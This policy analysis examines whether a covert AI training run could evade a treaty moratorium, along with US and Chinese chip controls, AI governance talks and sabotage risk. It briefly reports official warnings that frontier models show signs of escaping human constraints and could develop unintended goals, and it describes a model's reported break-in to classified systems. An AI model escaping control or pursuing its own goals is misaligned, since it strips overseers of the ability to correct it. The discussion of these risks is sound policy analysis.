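Suppose a state breaks a moratorium by training a model on 100,000 H100s for three months. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about 300 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a cluster of this size would need 150 to 200 megawatts of power. With chips like those at Horinger, it would need about 210 megawatts. Construction of a new site would probably attract attention well before training began, since Horinger's first building took 20 months to go from land clearing to operation. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hiding a site of this size as difficult but not impossible.

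Counting chips would help less, because the range in Epoch's smuggling estimate spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 such sites. Staff might give the project away, because large clusters need people to repair them constantly. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour.

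If satellites had a 70 per cent chance of exposing the site, and chip records and insiders 40 per cent each, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 89 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that the methods fail independently, which may not hold because a good cover story could explain both the building and the chips.

The state could instead use a data centre that everyone already knows about. Satellites would show nothing unusual, and without taps, sensors or checks inside the chips, other governments would have to rely on spies or insiders. At present such a run could easily go unnoticed.

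Small violations are harder still to detect. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about 29 days, using only 1.5 to 2 megawatts. Catching them through a chip registry would mean noticing 1,000 missing chips among some 20 million. One such run would not produce superintelligence, since many existing models took far more computation. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after three years the run that once took 100,000 chips would take about 3,700 and use roughly 5.5 to 7.5 megawatts.

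The draft treaty restricts research to prevent this, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Research needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace. Governments would therefore have to rely mainly on informants, interviews and intelligence to enforce the research restrictions.

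## What governments have done

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, but both have spent money, made rules and negotiated with each other. These actions are better evidence of what they believe and which courses they have chosen than speeches about winning the race or saving humanity. A government gives up more by turning away export revenue or holding back a finished model than its leader does by making a speech.

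### Building in the United States

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, which made "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security goal. Its more than 90 measures included faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. In the AiF article *Открыто и совместно. Только так можно использовать ИИ ради общего блага*, China's ambassador to Russia objected that the plan would tie allies more closely to Washington. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, so it did not take premise 4 entirely for granted.

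That November Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, then use them to train AI for research. It is meant to speed up science and does not require anyone to build superintelligence, so it is much less than the programme to acquire AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed a year earlier.

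Private companies still do nearly all frontier AI work. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged the leading companies to discuss putting about 5 per cent of their shares into a vehicle the government would choose. Zhou also sees a deep contradiction in Washington over who controls AI. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", while foreign media reported that American forces were using generative AI to pick targets in Iran.

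The United States is building AI in the sense that it backs domestic companies, but it has no state project. Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" sounds like premise 2, the decisive advantage. In the same post, according to CBS News, he called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". If he believes both things, he has strong reason to move quickly.

### Limits on American companies

Trump's government has nevertheless held some American models back. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion, quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. Trump then set up voluntary government reviews of models before their release. The June export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was aimed at foreigners but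 also cut off American users for a while.

thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes a press report in which Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that Trump would never create a formal licensing regime for AI. The same report said the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. Decisions made case by case can be quick, which is useful when a model turns out to be dangerous. But companies cannot plan around them, and China has no reason to count them as American restraint, since the president can reverse them whenever he likes.

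On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Three days earlier Trump had told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The accord is compatible with that statement because it covers how companies supervise their work, not how fast they go. It could still reduce the risk of losing control of AI if the auditors can examine unreleased models and the companies act on the auditors' findings.

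### Chips withheld and chips sold

The United States has relied mainly on chip controls to block rivals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first broad controls followed three weeks later. Qian heard much the same view in Washington four years later, but policy was far less steady in the years between than this suggests.

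| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales and asks for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
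| September 2025 | Extends controls to companies at least half owned by restricted ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 and asks for a 25 per cent share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Tightens limits on advanced chips, including those China rents abroad | Tighter |

Within eight months, the government went from restricting the H20 to allowing sales of the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. That strategy could make sense in a contest lasting many years, because Huawei would lose customers and Washington would gain leverage. It makes very little sense if the contest will be decided soon, because China would have the chips during the period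 that mattered.

The US most recently tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, while Nvidia faced a scandal over suspected Chinese spying. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a licence, and he plays down his differences with Lutnick over the restrictions. Trade talks, revenue, a scandal and rivalry between departments have all affected chip policy, so a Chinese analyst would be unwise to treat each change as a sign of how close Washington thinks superintelligence is.

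### What China is building

China's government has invested heavily in domestic technology, including through a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan in 2025. Its main AI policy, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, promotes the use of AI. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) claims that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers already use AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI.

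These are the goals of a state that expects to benefit from spreading AI through its economy, and Beijing has chosen to measure its success by adoption. The goals do not rule out a race to superintelligence, because the same chips and engineers could serve both purposes.

Chinese companies also give away their leading models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (parameters). Zhou notes that DeepSeek and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, follow the same strategy, and that these models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much. State media celebrate the releases. A government that thought one of these models might bring a decisive advantage would be very unlikely to let the public download it.

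This evidence has limits. China is behind, so it gives up less than the leader would by publishing a model, and cheap open models take business from American companies. Beijing could also keep the next generation of models closed if it came to see them as strategic weapons.

China's reluctance to buy American chips is more revealing, because it leaves the country short of chips now. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage within a year or two, they would probably want every chip they could get. Accepting a shortage to develop a domestic industry suggests that they expect a longer contest. However, Bessent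 has an interest in saying that licensed sales do little harm, and Chinese companies can do without some H200s because they smuggle chips and rent computing capacity abroad.

Some people in Chinese security circles want more self-reliance. One is Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to China's intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises his front-page article of 26 November in the Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's central school. Fu accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain others, and urges officials to depend less on foreign technology, stockpile strategic materials and prepare for the worst. A country would do all this whether it was preparing for supply cuts or for a much more dangerous rival.

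### Retaliation with raw materials

China can hinder American AI too. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chip-making equipment. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States.

In October 2025, China announced much broader rules on rare earths, ten days after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of restricted companies. The rules would have covered some goods made outside China with Chinese materials. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

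Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. China paused its new restrictions for a year and the United States paused the expansion of its control list, as The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported. China's controls had worked as a bargaining tool by helping it escape some of America's. The reported deal also covered tariffs, fentanyl, shipbuilding and soybeans, but included no limit on AI development. If Chinese leaders had thought American AI was about to threaten their independence, this would have been a good time to ask for such a limit.

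### Xi's warnings and the refusal to slow down

A month after warning in June about a loss of control, Xi said that countries must keep AI under human control. As early as 2021, Gao Wen, who directs one of China's main AI laboratories, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. In September 2025, for example, China published a revised AI safety framework that listed loss of control as a risk, but companies do not have to follow it.

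China's government remains unwilling to slow down. When Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI, the Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance. That same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI escaping on its own.

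Gao, a Chinese adviser, takes loss of control seriously but still opposes a slowdown. He told a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026 that development came first and that fear was no reason to restrict it, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. This is a large exception, because supporters of a moratorium fear those systems most. The two sides might agree on which systems to restrict but disagree about whether anybody can recognise them before building them.

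Other Chinese experts are more cautious. In China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says safety should come first, though the newspaper notes that his views are not necessarily its own. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds that Chinese academics and engineers increasingly question their government's push to accelerate AI, and that the leadership is listening to them more. Many of their objections are economic, such as wasteful competition between provinces, so the leadership could address them without treating superintelligence as a threat to survival.

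### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people intended and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

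Officials read Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, for guidance on policy, so it is significant that the journal printed this warning. The warning is close to what American researchers such as those at MIRI say, but it takes up one sentence in a long article. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, poor countries' lack of computing power, and unnamed countries that impose "unilateral export controls" and form small clubs outside the United Nations.

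Qing Yuan's recommendations are milder than the warning and do not include slowing development. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits, AI that always stays under human control, and room for companies to experiment. Because rivals distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposes that they start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be a realistic way to build trust, but it puts off dealing with loss of control.

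Observers disagree about what such signals will lead to. A New York Times opinion article on 23 November predicted that China would become alarmed about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans need not fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* called this fiction and said that China's policy already combined support for innovation with safety measures.

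The Global Times is a state newspaper, so we would expect its denial whether or not officials were worried. The New York Times' prediction has some support in China's record, because Beijing clamped down hard on technology companies in 2020 and 2021. But nothing China has done so far shows that a clampdown on frontier AI has begun. The Qiushi article is best read as permission for Chinese officials and scholars to openly discuss a threat to human survival. If Beijing delayed a leading model or offered to let foreigners inspect its data centres, that would be much stronger evidence of a new policy.

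### The talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the two governments' accounts differed each time.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said they had discussed "guardrails", but the White House confirmed no new dialogue | The leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, talks in November, and agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | The same channel and talks, but only respect for the American wording |
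| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi urged cooperation to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |

The most definite agreement came in September, because both governments announced the incident channel. If AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, the channel could help prevent the confusion over responsibility seen in RAND's exercises. The governments also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. But Trump ruled out openness about the technology itself, saying he was "not looking to open it up". He claimed that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", roughly twice ChinaTalk's estimate. There was also a minor dispute over terms, in which Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The dispute showed that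 each government could announce more agreement than the other would confirm.

Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that on 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He added that AI had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders then agreed on minimum safety guardrails. They also discussed superintelligence, though Trump said they did not discuss its definition.

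Bessent gave the only detailed account of the guardrails. The next day he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. An army that let drones choose individual targets would break the first rule but might comply with the second, depending on what counts as "major".

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried a sentence from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that is an appeal by Xi and does not mention armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may have both made the appeal and accepted the military rule. But it is hard to hold one side to a promise that only the other side describes in detail.

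In November 2024, Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes further by covering conventional forces, but it would be harder to check because inspectors would need to see how each army's command systems work. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would operate.

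If both sides kept the promise, an accidental war would be less likely, but the promise would not slow the development of superintelligence or make it easier to control. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments have also backed rival approaches to wider agreements. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that Xi had promoted a world AI organisation at the previous year's Asia-Pacific summit, while Washington rejected regulation by international bodies. China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026).

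### Whether either expects a decisive advantage soon

The United States and China are building AI, hindering each other and talking at the same time. Governments do not have to choose between building and blocking, and great powers that compete and trade normally do both. The balance differs because the United States has more to withhold and China has more reason to seek rules that would restrain the leader, as long as those rules do not keep China permanently in second place.

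On the whole, Washington and Beijing have acted as if AI were extremely important but unlikely to settle the contest between them soon. Washington licensed H200 sales to China and left American AI companies to compete with each other. Beijing let its companies publish their best models and used its strongest economic leverage to win relief on trade and export controls. A government that expected AI to give one side a decisive advantage within a year or two would probably deny its rival every useful chip if it were ahead, and perhaps merge its companies' projects. If it were behind, it would probably demand limits on the leader's AI before anything else.

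What governments do is imperfect evidence of what their leaders believe. Leaders may expect a decisive advantage from AI and still give in to companies that want to sell chips, or fail to make their own departments cooperate. They may also hide a crash programme behind ordinary commercial policy. Both governments appear more alarmed in 2026 than in 2025, with American emergency powers over advanced models, tighter limits on rented chips, and an article in Qiushi about an intelligence explosion. American chip policy changed direction several times in 2025 alone, so past restraint is a poor guide to what either government would do if it came to believe its rival was close to such an advantage.

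### Why the absence of public sabotage proves little

Neither country has publicly accused the other of sabotaging a frontier AI project. But covert sabotage is meant to stay hidden, and the victim may want to hide it too. A company might fear losing investors, and a government might fear public pressure to retaliate, as Syria's did in 2007. Engineers might not even recognise an attack, because large training runs often break down without sabotage. The lack of accusations may therefore give MAIM's critics only weak evidence that states are unwilling to act as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

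Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival sabotaged an AI project in the past year, and that such an attack would become public one time in five. If it hears of no attack, it should lower its estimate only to about 26 per cent.

The United States and China accuse each other of preparing for this sort of conflict. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American power, water and transport systems to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. In October 2025 China accused the National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps its national time. Neither case involved an AI developer, but attacking one would take much the same skills. The public record is good evidence that neither country has openly struck a major data centre, since such a strike would be almost impossible to hide, but it is weaker evidence that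 neither has tried covert sabotage.
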